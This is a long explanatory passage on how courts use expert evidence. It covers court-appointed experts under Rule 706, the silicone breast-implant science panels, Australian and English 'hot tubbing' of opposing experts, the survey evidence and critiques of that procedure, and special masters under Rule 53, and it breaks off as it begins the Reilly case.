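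Delay makes it especially hard to appoint an expert in a jury trial. A judge can pause a trial for weeks while an expert prepares if there is no jury, but cannot easily keep a jury waiting that long. Of 21 experts whom judges appointed immediately before or during a trial, only one was for a jury trial.

In a dispute over a school for children with multiple disabilities, a court-appointed expert helped mainly by getting missing evidence collected, which mattered more than a third opinion on the evidence the court already had. The proposed site was allegedly on an earthquake fault, and outstanding experts on both sides had, in the judge's view, become advocates. He could have ruled against the plaintiffs for failing to prove their claim, but the defendants had denied them access to the tests that might have proved it. After the trial, he reopened the case and appointed an expert, who recommended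 specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed construction to go ahead.

Appointments seem to have remained unusual since then. In 2013, Sidak knew of only a handful of federal cases in which a court had publicly reported using a neutral economist. The book chapter *Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706* describes growing use in bankruptcy courts but notes that federal judges are generally reluctant to appoint experts. Rule 706 was last amended in 2011. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, shows that in May 2026 the federal committee on evidence rules was considering changes to other rules, including an amendment to Rule 609 and a new Rule 707. Judges did get more help in assessing science themselves when the fourth edition of their reference manual came out on 31 December 2025, as Dechert's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence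 Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts* reports.

### How often courts follow the expert

Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved in line with the appointed expert's advice or testimony. Of the 58 who answered, 51 said yes. Two said no, and both had decided on legal grounds that did not depend on the technical question. Two more said the expert had explained the issues without giving advice, and three had combined information from the expert and other sources.

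The figure of 51 overstates how decisive the experts were. In 21 of those cases, the judge volunteered that the expert's opinion had not been the only factor, or even the most important one. Seven of the 21 settled after the expert reported. In the other 14, the expert helped the judge make sense of the remaining evidence, and in three of these the appointed expert confirmed the testimony of a party's expert whom the judge had doubted.

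Judges also tend to appoint experts when one side has offered no credible evidence or when the two sides seem evenly matched. Cecil and Willging point out that almost any new testimony could settle the matter in either situation. Their result therefore cannot show how much influence an appointed expert would have in an ordinary case, and it does not show whether the experts were right.

The asbestos cases of Carl Rubin, a federal judge in Ohio, give the clearest picture of how juries responded to court-appointed experts. Rubin routinely appointed a medical expert when the parties' doctors gave opposite diagnoses. At trial he asked the expert how they had prepared, whether they had an opinion on whether the plaintiff had an asbestos-related disease, and what that opinion was. The side hurt by the answer could then cross-examine the expert. Juries agreed with the court's expert about whether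 the plaintiff had a disease in 13 of 16 cases.

In another group of cases, a physician examined a large number of workers who blamed their working conditions for their injuries. The juries followed the physician's findings on every worker, and those findings sometimes favoured the plaintiff and sometimes the defendant. So the juries were probably not favouring one side, but they may have accepted the findings without assessing the reasons for them. Cecil and Willging were cautious about concluding that jurors defer to appointed experts, because mock-jury experiments had not found that jurors gave them more weight.

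Deference may still have been sensible in asbestos cases. A diagnosis is a fairly narrow question, and Kaplan's example of the radiologist who found whichever disease the litigation required shows how unreliable a hired diagnosis could be. But nobody independently established which of Rubin's 16 plaintiffs were ill, so the figure of 13 measures agreement rather than accuracy.

### The breast-implant panels

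In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone-gel breast implants, claiming the implants had caused connective tissue disease and other illnesses throughout the body. Sam Pointer, a federal judge in Alabama, handled the pretrial stages of more than 27,000 of these cases. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) compared the panel of experts Pointer appointed with a much cheaper one in Oregon.

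The parties' attitudes to a neutral panel changed with their tactical position. In 1994 one of the defendants suggested one, and Pointer declined, partly because the science was moving fast. Two years later, judges in New York and Oregon started looking for their own experts. Lawyers for the women feared that those judges would exclude their experts and keep their cases from reaching a jury, so they asked Pointer, whom they trusted more, to appoint a national panel, and the defendants objected.

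In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones had about 70 cases and 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' scientific witnesses. He wanted help with the motions but did not want more witnesses at trial, so he appointed four technical advisers: an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist (a specialist in diseases of the joints and connective tissue), an immunologist and a biochemist. The first three heard the parties' experts one field at a time, and the biochemist joined after the hearing.

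Jones asked the advisers whether each expert's opinion rested on accepted scientific reasoning and reliable data, whether the data supported the conclusion, and whether they applied to the disease in question. He also asked what other evidence, such as animal studies or clinical experience, could justify a conclusion about cause if epidemiological studies were missing or inconclusive.

The advisers reported separately after about four months. Three found little scientific support for the plaintiffs' experts. The epidemiologist generally thought the plaintiffs' epidemiologists had used accepted reasoning and methods, but Jones excluded their testimony on other grounds. In December 1996 he excluded all the evidence linking implants to these diseases, then suspended the resulting judgment until Pointer's panel reported. The parties paid for the process, which cost about $76,000.

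Pointer appointed a national panel of an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist under Rule 706. He asked them whether the published research provided a scientific basis for concluding that implants caused the diseases, and whether reasonable scientists might disagree with the panel's conclusions. *Judge convenes medical panel to assess breast implant claims* (Business Insurance, 1997) reported that the panel heard both sides' experts for three days in July 1997. The parties also sent the panel more than 2,000 documents.

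Their report, in November 1998, gave little support to the plaintiffs:

- The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal evidence showed no effect on how often autoimmune disease occurred or how severe it was.
- The immunologist criticised many of the available studies and found no silicone-induced abnormality in the immune cells of women with implants.
- The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or together.
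- The rheumatologist found that many of the reported complaints were common in the general population and that no distinctive features pointed to silicone.

Lawyers then questioned the four scientists under oath, first in February 1999 and again over eight days in April, when a crew filmed the testimony for use in later trials. The scientists were surprised by how much the lawyers demanded. They had to search for private notes and drafts, and one thought the report should be judged on its scientific merit, without depositions.

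The process took about three years. The panel cost $940,000, of which the federal courts paid $734,000, and the parties paid another $1.16 million for the lawyers Pointer appointed to represent the scientists. Spread over 27,000 cases, the total comes to about $78 a case, compared with roughly $1,100 a case in Oregon. The comparison is rough, since many cases settled without using the panel's work, but it shows why a panel makes most sense when the same scientific question recurs in thousands of lawsuits.

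Independent scientific groups later examined related questions and reached conclusions that agreed with both panels'. This is much better evidence of accuracy than researchers usually have for a court procedure, although the groups read much of the same research as the panels and could have repeated its errors. Both implant judges decided which fields they needed before looking for experts, whereas the experts who persuaded Judge Shoob in *Wells* did not include an epidemiologist.

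According to Pointer, cases settled at about the same rate while the panel worked, but claims of disease throughout the body lost value. Other judges cited the report when excluding similar evidence. One judge refused to let a jury hear the panel's findings, and it reached the opposite conclusion and awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. The videos, which Pointer had expected to be the panel's main product, were still being edited in March 2001, when few cases remained.

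Another benefit, according to a defence lawyer, was that the parties' experts admitted things in front of fellow scientists on the panel that they would not normally have admitted to opposing lawyers. Defence lawyers had reason to like the process, but the observation is plausible, because a specialist can recognise an evasive answer that a lawyer or juror would miss.

### Who counts as neutral

The strongest doubts about appointed experts concern how judges find them. Cecil and Willging worried that a judge's friends and contacts might represent a narrow range of opinion, especially if the judge had met them while practising law for one type of client. They found no sign that this had caused harm, but they had interviewed the judges who chose the experts, and those judges were unlikely to have noticed any. In Oregon, Judge Jones found his advisers with the help of a prominent medical professor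 who was his first cousin. The lawyers did not object to the professor, but several complained that they had little say over the advisers and knew little about them.

Pointer used a more careful method. A six-member selection panel searched nationally, checked candidates' ties to the companies and made them sign a form declaring any conflicts of interest. But during the depositions, the plaintiffs' lawyers discovered that one of the four scientists had raised money from a defendant for an unrelated conference. The scientist had declared a $5,000 contribution from one company but not $500 from another, and had other contacts too, including a $750 payment for attending a half-day meeting. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to dismiss the whole panel. He refused, finding that the scientist's work was unbiased and the instructions had been ambiguous, but he let the lawyers question the scientist about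 it at length on film.

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued more broadly that companies now paid for so much medical research that looking for unbiased scientists was pointless. Pointer replied that accepting this argument would rule out many of the academics best qualified to help. Insisting on neutrality can therefore exclude valuable expertise, but that does not show the payments were harmless.

Excluding people who have already taken a position also has a drawback, because in the implant cases it removed those who knew the subject best. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had publicly endorsed a statement that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, so Jones's adviser had to come from Washington state. The national selection panel passed over researchers who had studied the effects of implants.

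Scientific organisations tried to make the search easier. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) set up a project called Court Appointed Scientific Experts to find suitable scientists and engineers for individual federal cases. When Hooper and colleagues wrote, the project was expected to start taking requests in early 2001, and Duke University was building a similar register that would also serve state courts. Such projects can help judges look beyond the people they already know, but they can do little about how rarely judges seek court-appointed experts. In CancerNetwork's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses*, Cecil recalls that in 1990 he and his colleagues found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than appointments.

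### When the field itself is divided or wrong

An honest expert with no financial ties may still belong to one school of thought. One judge told Cecil and Willging that "in most fields, there is no neutral" and that appointing an expert therefore amounts to deciding the case. *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation* criticizes proposals for appointed panels for failing to account for the circumstances that shape which scientific evidence gets produced. A panel can review research on a product only if someone has already paid for studies of it.

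Courts can reduce the risk by appointing several experts and asking them about the range of respectable opinion, as Pointer did. Separate reports also help. Jones's advisers wrote separately, so the parties could see that the epidemiologist was less critical of the plaintiffs' experts than the other three were. In 1994, Posner suggested having the two sides' experts jointly choose a third, because neither would knowingly accept someone committed to the opposing school.

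None of these measures would help if nearly everyone in the field were wrong, as fire investigators were about the signs of arson. A panel like Pointer's would repeat the mistake across thousands of cases, whereas different juries hearing party experts might at least reach different answers. An appointed expert is therefore a better choice in a field that has tested its methods against known results than in one that relies mainly on professional agreement.

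The risk that jurors will defer too much is less worrying when the field is sound, because deference would then usually lead them to the right answer. The committee that drafted Rule 706 still warned that appointed experts acquire "an aura of infallibility to which they are not entitled". Finnegan's *Experts in Patent Cases* describes a case in which a patent owner argued that it had in effect been denied its right to a jury trial because the jurors knew the expert was neutral. The appeals court acknowledged the difficulty but let the appointment stand.

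Judges can tell jurors to give the appointed expert no extra weight, or conceal who made the appointment. But the expert's independence from both sides is relevant, and jurors who do not know about it might treat the expert as just another hired witness.

### What the parties do in response

A court-appointed expert could also make the parties less willing to look for evidence. The economists Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh modelled this problem in 2020.

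Suppose a company can pay $30,000 for an investigation with a 60% chance of finding a decisive fact, and proving that fact would save it $60,000. The investigation is worth $36,000 on average, so the company pays for it. If the court appoints an expert who has a 50% chance of finding the same fact independently, the company's investigation makes a difference only when the expert misses it. Its value falls to $18,000, so the company cancels it. The court's chance of learning the fact drops from 60% to 50%, even though the expert is neutral and competent. If the company still investigated, the chance would be 80%.

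The result depends on the expert's chance of finding the fact and on how much the company has at stake. An expert with a 70% chance would leave the court better informed even if the company did nothing, and a company with much more at stake would investigate anyway. The implant manufacturers had plenty of reasons to keep gathering evidence. The danger is greater in smaller cases, and under a single joint expert regime, where the parties may be unable to present a rival expert's findings.

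The prospect of an appointment can also improve what the parties offer. About a third of the judges who had appointed an expert only once told Cecil and Willging that they had used the threat of an appointment to encourage settlement. One judge who had never appointed an expert found that merely raising the possibility led lawyers to settle or to "tone down the position of their expert". These are the judges' own impressions, and a more moderate position is not always more accurate.

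Sidak makes a similar argument from experience. Posner, while sitting as a trial judge, nominated him as a neutral expert on damages in two patent disputes in 2012 and 2013, and he served in one of them. He argues that neutral economists would help courts understand conflicting calculations and encourage prompt settlements, and that the benefits would "surely exceed the costs". He chairs an economic consultancy, so he has an interest in the idea, and one appointment is little evidence for so confident a claim. But damages are a promising use for neutral experts, because party experts can produce very different figures for the same dispute. In Oracle's suit against Google over software for mobile devices, where the judge appointed an independent economist, Oracle's estimates ran from $1.4 billion to $6.1 billion and Google's from nothing to $100 million.

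The case for an appointment is strongest when one side cannot afford an expert, because the appointment then discourages little private investigation. Thirteen of the 45 judges who had made a single appointment described cases in which at least one party had offered no expert testimony, usually because it could not pay. In one case, a prisoner complained about the treatment of a broken bone. The state called the prison doctor who had treated him, and the prisoner had no expert. The court appointed one, who found that the care fell below professional standards.

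## The case for questioning opposing experts together

In concurrent evidence, the parties still choose their own experts, but the experts testify together, usually with the judge leading the discussion. The tribunal still hears more than one opinion, which supporters regard as an advantage over a single neutral expert. Rares (2017), in *Using the "Hot Tub"*, quotes Garry Downes, a fellow judge of Australia's Federal Court, who thought the argument for a single expert wrongly assumed that "in fields of expert knowledge there is only one answer".

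### From Australian tribunals to the courts

Judges distrusted experts hired by the parties long before anyone tried questioning them together. In 1876 Sir George Jessel, a senior English judge, recalled a case from his time as a barrister in which his solicitor consulted 68 experts before finding one who supported their client.

In *Merton and the Hot Tub*, Edmond (2009) traces concurrent evidence to Australian experiments in the 1970s. Justice Rogers tried the technique in court in a 1985 insurance case. An early promoter was Justice Lockhart, president of the Trade Practices Tribunal, which heard competition cases. In a case reported in 1995, he had four economists explain their opinions in turn and then comment on each other's. The lawyers then cross-examined them, and could question them one at a time or put the same subject to all four. The economists' oral evidence took three and a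 half hours.

A survey of Australian judges, published in 1999 by Ian Freckelton, Prasuna Reddy and Hugh Selby, encouraged reformers to go further. Asked for the most serious problem with expert evidence, 35% of the judges named bias. Another 35% named the lawyers' questioning or the experts' language: 14% chose poor questioning by the lawyer who had called the expert, 11% poor cross-examination and 10% difficult language.

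Reformers concentrated on bias, but concurrent evidence more obviously addresses the other complaints, because it lets experts explain themselves in their own words. The survey is also better evidence about those complaints than about bias, because a judge knows when an explanation is confusing but can't easily tell a biased expert from one who sincerely holds an unusual view.

Peter McClellan did much to make the procedure routine, first as chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales and then in the state's Supreme Court. By 2009 the Federal Court and several other courts and tribunals had formally adopted it. It suited Australia because most of the country had effectively abolished juries in civil cases by the late 1980s, so a judge could chair a discussion between experts without having to manage a jury.

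New South Wales judges have also used concurrent evidence in criminal trials without a jury, when both sides agreed. In one trial, two experts discussed how fast a vehicle was travelling when it crossed the crest of a dune. Rares doubts that the procedure could work before a criminal jury, partly because a court probably could not make an unwilling defendant call an expert during the prosecution's case.

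### From separate reports to joint questioning

Each side's expert first writes a separate report. Under the code of conduct attached to the Federal Court's October 2016 practice note, the expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. In the report, the expert must list the assumptions and facts behind each opinion and state when there is too little research or data for a firm conclusion.

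The experts then meet without the lawyers. New South Wales rules forbid them from following any instruction to avoid agreement. Afterwards, they write a joint statement listing what they agree on, what they dispute and why.

The joint statement can narrow a dispute greatly because party experts often disagree only about the facts they have assumed. Rares explains that each side gives its expert its own version of events, and nobody asks what the expert would conclude if the other side's version were true. He first saw the effect as a barrister, in a dispute over the value of an easement (a right over someone else's land). The expert reports made a pile more than a metre high, but joint statements resolved most of the questions other than the valuation itself. Two valuers put the easement at between $20 million and $30 million, while the other two put it at around $1 million. The four testified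 together and finished in a day and a quarter. Rares estimates that cross-examining them separately would have taken well over six days.

The remaining disagreements become the agenda for the hearing. The parties may draft it together, but some judges prefer to write it themselves. Lawyers tend to list too many issues, for fear that omitting one will lose them the case.

At the hearing, the experts take the oath together and sit side by side. Rares recently put seven in the jury box. He gives the experts a single microphone so that only one can speak at a time. They explain in their own words what they think the main issues are and comment on each other's explanations. They may also question each other directly as they discuss each topic. Some AI debate protocols also include direct questioning.

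The lawyers question the experts on each topic too. A lawyer who gets a puzzling answer from the other side's expert can immediately ask their own expert about it. In an ordinary trial, the lawyer would have to get whispered advice and then work out the next question. The judge may finish the topic by summarising each expert's position and inviting corrections.

Sometimes the discussion shows that the experts have been answering different questions. In *ASIC v Cassimatis*, a case about whether a financial adviser had properly assessed its clients' risk of losing their homes, two experts disagreed about whether to count the home as part of a client's investments. One had asked how risky all the client's assets were together, and so included the home. The other had asked how likely the investments were to do so badly that the client would have to sell the home, and so excluded it. Once this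 became clear, they generally agreed. A judge who had simply picked the more convincing expert would have missed how little they really disagreed.

### Re Baby X and the different forms of the procedure

*Re Baby X* (2011), an English case about the care of a disabled child, shows how a judge can benefit from questioning experts together. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Concurrent Expert Evidence and 'Hot-Tubbing' in English Litigation since the 'Jackson Reforms'* (2016), a study by a Civil Justice Council working group, reproduces the judge's account. Mr Justice Ryder drew up an agenda from three experts' reports and discussions, with contributions from the lawyers. The experts took the oath together, and he asked each the same questions, one topic at a time. He encouraged them to add to their own evidence or explain another expert's. The lawyers could cross-examine them after each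 topic.

Ryder found that the experts concentrated on the key issues and avoided "adversarial point scoring". Evidence that might have taken two days of court time was finished within four hours. The two days were an estimate, and every party had agreed to the procedure, so these lawyers may have been unusually cooperative. Still, the saving is large enough that it would remain even if the estimate were moderately wrong. The time saved does not show whether Ryder understood the child's needs better than he would have after an ordinary hearing.

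The judge led the questioning in *Re Baby X*, which is what English lawyers usually mean by hot tubbing. In the "back-to-back" form, the experts also take the oath together, but the lawyers examine and cross-examine one expert on the first topic, then the other, before moving on to the next topic. The judge hears the competing answers close together, but the experts do not discuss them with each other. English courts often use this form for long lists of building defects or items of medical care.

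Hybrid forms combine a joint discussion with ordinary cross-examination. In *Fluor v ZPMC*, a dispute over steel piles for an offshore wind farm, Mr Justice Edwards-Stuart planned to start each topic by asking the two experts to spend about ten minutes summarising their opinions and explaining where they differed. Each side's lawyer would then cross-examine for about ten minutes, after which the judge would ask the experts what they now considered the real point in dispute. Mr Justice Hayden departed further from the usual model in *Re N*, a case about life-sustaining treatment for a woman with advanced multiple sclerosis. Lawyers questioned one doctor at a time in the witness box, while the other doctors could disagree from elsewhere in the courtroom.

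The rules leave judges plenty of room for such variations. The Federal Court Rules of 2011 allow Australian federal judges to order experts to confer, write a joint statement and testify together. In England, Practice Direction 35 has given judges a similar power since April 2013, which they can use without the parties' consent. The direction sets out the judge-led form but lets the judge modify it. The lawyers may test an expert's view or ask for clarification, but the direction describes full cross-examination as generally "neither necessary nor appropriate". The Council's working group wanted the direction to cover the back-to-back and hybrid forms explicitly, and drafted guidance to help judges choose between them.

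### What the judges expect to gain

McClellan's case for concurrent evidence begins with experts' discomfort in ordinary trials. In his experience, many well-qualified people refuse to testify because they regard the process as a game in which they can answer only the questions lawyers choose to ask. If a less hostile procedure persuades them to testify, lawyers will have more experts to choose from and courts will depend less on habitual witnesses. McClellan also found that shy experts soon relaxed and contributed fully.

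He and Rares both argue that a colleague's presence makes an expert more careful. A witness may get away with giving a lawyer a vague or exaggerated answer, but not when someone who understands the subject is about to respond. Rares says lawyers also waste less time, because they can find out at once whether an answer they do not understand is evasive or merely technical. He has often seen experts reach a consensus while testifying.

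The procedure also makes it easier to compare experts. Peter Heerey, another Federal Court judge, pointed out that in an ordinary trial a judge may have to compare one expert with the "half-remembered evidence" of another from weeks before. The earlier expert may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold. When both answer the same question within minutes of each other, on the same assumptions, the judge can see exactly where they disagree. McClellan thought this greatly improved a judge's ability to decide which expert to accept. He also reported that evidence that would once have taken several days could be heard in half that time, or as little as a fifth.

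Answers given side by side should be easier to follow, and even the procedure's critics mostly accept this. The claim that experts become less partisan goes much further, because a colleague's presence would have to outweigh the effects of being chosen by one side and working on its case for months.

### The Manchester pilot and the Civil Justice Council's survey

Rupert Jackson, an English appeal judge, reviewed the cost of civil litigation in 2009 and heard judges and lawyers in New South Wales praise the procedure. At his suggestion, specialist courts in Manchester began a pilot in June 2010. Hazel Genn, a professor at University College London, monitored the pilot and published her findings in 2013. David Waksman, the judge in charge, wrote his own account, which Jackson attached to his lecture *Concurrent Expert Evidence* (2016).

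According to Waksman, judges ordered concurrent evidence for valuers, accountants, engineers and handwriting experts, among others. Most of the cases settled before trial. In the rest, the lawyers usually agreed that the procedure had saved time and money without making the trial less fair. The judge got at least a concise note of the real differences between the experts, and in the best cases those differences narrowed as they spoke. Nobody rejected the procedure merely because a case was too complex. It did not suit cases in which one side planned a serious attack on an expert's competence, independence or credibility, and those still needed traditional cross-examination.

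Both sides had to consent to the pilot, so it probably attracted cooperative lawyers and experts whose disagreements were manageable. It showed that English courts could question opposing experts together, but not how this would turn out when the parties were determined to contest every point.

The Civil Justice Council, which keeps the civil courts of England and Wales under review, looked at the procedure again in 2016. Its working group sent questionnaires to about 50 judges and reached lawyers and expert witnesses through blogs, articles and professional bodies. It received replies from 14 judges, 33 lawyers and 51 experts. The table shows how many thought hot tubbing had worked better than other methods.

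| Hot tubbing did better at... | Judges | Lawyers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving hearing time | 6 of 6 | 18 of 32 (56%) | 37 of 51 (73%) |
| Saving the parties money | 2 of 6 | 9 of 32 (28%) | 23 of 51 (45%) |
| Improving the quality of the evidence | 5 of 6 | 27 of 32 (84%) | 30 of 51 (59%) |
| Helping the court decide disputed issues | 6 of 6 | 30 of 32 (94%) | 36 of 51 (71%) |

Only six judges answered these questions, and all six had ordered the procedure themselves. The working group reports that 83% of judges saw better evidence, which is five of the six. The lawyers' answers are weak evidence about English courts, because 21 of the 32 had encountered hot tubbing in arbitration, where the parties choose a private decision-maker who may be an expert in the field. Only four had seen it in a court in England or Wales.

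The respondents were also judging different versions of the procedure. More than a quarter of the experts said the lawyers conducted a full cross-examination after the judge's questions, and some sessions took place after an ordinary cross-examination. This may explain some of the disagreement about time savings. Of the 14 lawyers who did not report a saving, five had also seen experts undergo full cross-examination.

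The finding on cost deserves more weight because it disappointed people who otherwise liked the procedure. A shorter hearing reduces the fees for attending court, but lawyers must still prepare a cross-examination in case the judge's questions leave something out. The judge also has to master the reports before the hearing. Jackson argued that judges would have to do that work eventually and that doing it early makes the judgment easier to write. This is reasonable, but saving the judge time does not reduce what the client pays.

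Of the 50 experts asked, 22 said that experts testified more neutrally when they gave evidence concurrently, and 21 said that they did not. More of them, 31, said that concurrent evidence was easier for the court to understand. These answers fit the modest case for the procedure better than the ambitious one.

The survey is most useful for identifying problems, since even a few honest complaints are enough to show that a problem exists. Of 49 experts, 19 (39%) said that the court had not asked them the same questions as their opponent, which is not always unfair, because experts with different specialities may need different questions. But 30 of the 49 said that the judge had not alternated who answered first. One claimant's expert had to speak before two defence experts and could not answer them until he interrupted to ask the judge for permission. And 34 said that the judge had not invited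 them to question the other expert, so most did not get the direct exchange that distinguishes a discussion from a series of interviews.

Experts also complained of late notice. Eighteen of the 51 learned only on the day of the hearing that they would testify together, and another 20 learned after the last pretrial review or in the final weeks. One had five minutes' warning. Most said the news had not changed how they prepared, though a few wrote questions for the opposing expert or prepared a short presentation. The working group recommended that experts receive a copy of the order as soon as a judge makes it.

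A survey like this cannot show how common such problems are, because people with strong feelings or good memories of a case are more likely to reply. It also cannot show that hot tubbing produces more correct decisions. Separating the effect of the format from the effect of which cases were chosen for it would require presenting the same dispute in both formats, as researchers have tried to do in controlled experiments.

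Jackson gathered opinions more casually. In May 2016 a large set of construction barristers asked its members about the procedure and got 15 replies. Seven were favourable, three were hostile, four expressed no view on its merits, and one came from a barrister who had forgotten the procedure existed. Jackson noticed that most of the hostile judges and lawyers he knew of had never used it. People may come to like the procedure after using it, or those who dislike the idea may avoid it.

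### Edmond's critique

Gary Edmond, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, observed concurrent evidence over several months and conducted more than 50 interviews with experts, lawyers, judges and court staff. He accepts that the procedure can help judges understand the evidence, but disputes that it makes experts behave like disinterested scientists.

Edmond thinks supporters of concurrent evidence have an idealised picture of science, in which researchers share their work freely and follow the evidence. The sociologist Robert Merton described such norms in 1942, but later research found that scientists often depart from them. In a study of NASA scientists in the early 1970s, Ian Mitroff found that some of the most eminent were secretive, resented criticism and clung to favourite theories against the evidence. If colleagues do not reliably restrain one another in the laboratory,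 Edmond sees little reason to expect them to do so in court. Opposing experts also often sit in the courtroom during ordinary trials, so he asks whether seating them together would change their behaviour.

One answer is that questioning experts together lets the opposing expert correct a false statement immediately, in front of the judge. An expert at the back of the court can only whisper to a lawyer, who may not understand the point or may raise it too late. Immediate correction helps the judge catch partisan testimony, but it does not necessarily make the testimony less partisan. The even split among the Council's experts favours Edmond on that narrower point.

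He also predicts that lawyers will adapt. If they cannot attend the experts' meeting or control the questions, they have more reason to hire someone who will not make damaging concessions. Experienced witnesses would then become more valuable, the opposite of what McClellan hoped for. Rares replies to a similar argument that lawyers auditioned experts long before concurrent evidence existed. Jessel's 68 experts show that they did, but the new procedure could still make a stubborn expert more valuable. Neither writer gives figures on whom lawyers hired before and after the change.

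Some sessions have failed. In one New South Wales case, Justice Harrison wrote that the concurrent evidence had degenerated into "an interdisciplinary brawl". In another, the experts could not agree on what they had said at their pretrial meetings. A barrister told Edmond that experts in the witness box did not cross-examine each other. Questioning experts together therefore does not guarantee cooperation, but Edmond also found many reported decisions in which judges praised the procedure and said it had saved days or weeks.

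Even in an orderly session, the judge can rely on poor clues about which expert to believe. In *Halverson v. Dobler*, a patient had suffered a catastrophic brain injury, and the court had to decide whether a doctor had been negligent in not ordering an electrocardiogram. McClellan, who heard the case, called the concurrent evidence highly productive, although the cardiologists still disagreed on critical issues. He was impressed by a general practitioner who made "reasonable and appropriate concessions" and noted that two others did not always do so. Edmond objects that an expert's readiness to concede is little indication of whether an opinion rests on good evidence. Judge Shoob made an inference similar to McClellan's in *Wells* when he trusted Buehler partly for declining to blame the spermicide for the cleft lip. An experienced witness can also learn which small points to concede without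 weakening their main opinion.

### Dominant personalities

Henry Ergas, an economist, and Geoffrey Davies, a former appeal judge in Queensland, feared that the more confident expert would win. Ergas also thought that economists would seldom approach the discussion systematically and that short sessions would keep it superficial. In 2017 Rares said he knew of no instance of an expert being overawed or outperformed in this way, though he admitted that people rarely publicise their poor performances.

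By then the Council's survey had found a few cases of one expert dominating another. A lawyer had seen an expert defer to a more senior colleague. An expert who knew his opponent said that he had become more vocal as the other man grew quieter, and another described the sessions as almost a case of "who dominates wins". Alex Gunning, a barrister with experience of joint sessions in arbitration, replied that an expert who would be outmatched in a joint session would also be embarrassed under cross-examination. That is probably true of weak experts, but a competent expert may stay quiet because he dislikes interrupting. The judge can help by alternating who speaks first and asking the quieter expert for a reply. The working group also advised judges, in its draft guidance, to consider whether the experts had similar seniority before ordering a joint session.

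### False agreement

David Grant, an English construction judge, calls the joint statement "often one of the most valuable documents in the case". Mistakes in it are dangerous because it is influential. Experts may use the same words for different ideas, or one may give way in a private meeting on a point that cross-examination would have exposed as doubtful. A lawyer told the working group about a judge who refused to allow cross-examination on issues he thought the joint statement had settled. Experts must explain their disagreements but not necessarily their agreements, so a false agreement can be hard to detect.

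Edmond has a more troubling version of this worry. Suppose three neurosurgeons, hired by opposing sides, meet privately to discuss whether a fourth was negligent. All of them may prefer a standard of care that protects neurosurgeons from lawsuits. By agreeing, they can also avoid cross-examination and still collect their fees for the preparation. Agreement between adversaries is normally good evidence, as it was in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiment, because one of them would gain by exposing a falsehood. It is much weaker evidence when the experts share an interest that neither party has noticed.

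Rares, by contrast, thinks such agreements show that experts have kept their independence, because they often agree on a point that will defeat one side's case. This does suggest that they are not simply obeying their clients, but they could still be loyal to their profession. Letting the lawyers question the experts about anything important in the agreed part of the statement would be a partial safeguard. The working group's draft rules do not guarantee this, although they would allow questions that test an expert's view or bring out an aspect of an issue that the judge has missed.

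### Lost cross-examination

Lawyers often dislike concurrent evidence because they lose control of the questions. Some of their resistance may be professional pride, but a party is also worse off if its lawyer cannot expose a weak expert. One lawyer in the survey thought the process "lets very poor experts off the hook". Another found that questions from judges and arbitrators were usually less rigorous. In *Streetmap v Google*, a competition case, the judge cut short Google's cross-examination because the economists had already addressed the same points.

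Rares answers that a judge can still allow rigorous conventional cross-examination within a joint session, including an attack on an expert's honesty. He is right that nothing in the procedure prevents this, but the parties depend on the judge to permit it, and a judge who has spent hours leading the discussion may feel that every important question has already come up.

The judge's preparation is therefore crucial. Edwards-Stuart compared it to writing notes for a cross-examination in every discipline, and another judge admitted to usually having time only to skim the reports. A judge who has only skimmed them may not know what to ask, and an expert in the survey wondered what safeguards there would be if the judge started down the wrong track. A hybrid session provides one safeguard, because lawyers who have worked on the case for months can raise what the judge has missed. It can still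 save time. In *Fluor*, each side could have up to two hours of cross-examination in each discipline, and the experts finished in three days. Edwards-Stuart thought the traditional method would probably have taken five.

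## The case for delegating technical findings to special masters

A judge who has no time to study the experts' reports can appoint a special master to do it. The master hears the evidence on part of the case and writes findings for the judge to review. The parties can still call their own experts, but those experts must persuade someone who may spend months on one question or who has already decided many similar ones.

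### What Rule 53 allows

American federal judges appoint masters under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. They may give a master any duties the parties consent to, except presiding over a jury trial. Without consent, a master may hold trial proceedings only on issues that the judge would decide without a jury, and only if there is some "exceptional condition" or the issue involves accounts or a difficult calculation of damages. Judges may also delegate work before or after trial, such as ruling on which documents a party must hand over, if no available judge in the district could do it effectively and in time.

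These limits reflect an old suspicion of delegation. In *La Buy v. Howes Leather* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled against a trial judge who had sent two complicated antitrust cases to a master, because it thought complexity made an experienced judge more necessary. The committee that rewrote Rule 53 in 2003 still wanted the use of masters to be exceptional, but it suggested that a master with expert knowledge could greatly help a judge interpret a patent.

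Before making an appointment, the judge must hear from the parties, who may suggest candidates. The master must meet the same conflict-of-interest standards as a judge, unless the parties waive them. The judge's order sets the master's duties, deadlines and pay, which the parties usually cover. Unless the judge orders otherwise, the master can run hearings, compel witnesses to testify and penalise a party that withholds evidence.

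The master files a report, and the parties normally have 21 days to object. The judge must decide any objection to a finding of fact or a conclusion of law afresh, or "de novo". Before 2003, the judge had to accept a master's factual findings unless they were "clearly erroneous" (Whitehair, 2016, *Research on Fed. R. Civ. P. 53 from subcommittee member Greg Whitehair*). Suppose a master puts a company's lost profits at $2 million, and the company objects that they were $3 million. Under the old standard, a judge who slightly preferred $2.5 million would have had to accept the master's figure. Now the judge must reach an independent figure, unless the parties have agreed, with the judge's consent, to a weaker form of review.

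### Technical advisers and *Reilly*

A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence but makes no findings. The leading American case on advisers concerned Heather Reilly, who suffered severe brain damage at birth in 1984 after a doctor at a naval hospital delayed her delivery. The government admitted liability, so the trial was about how much it owed. Experts for both sides testified about her lost earnings.

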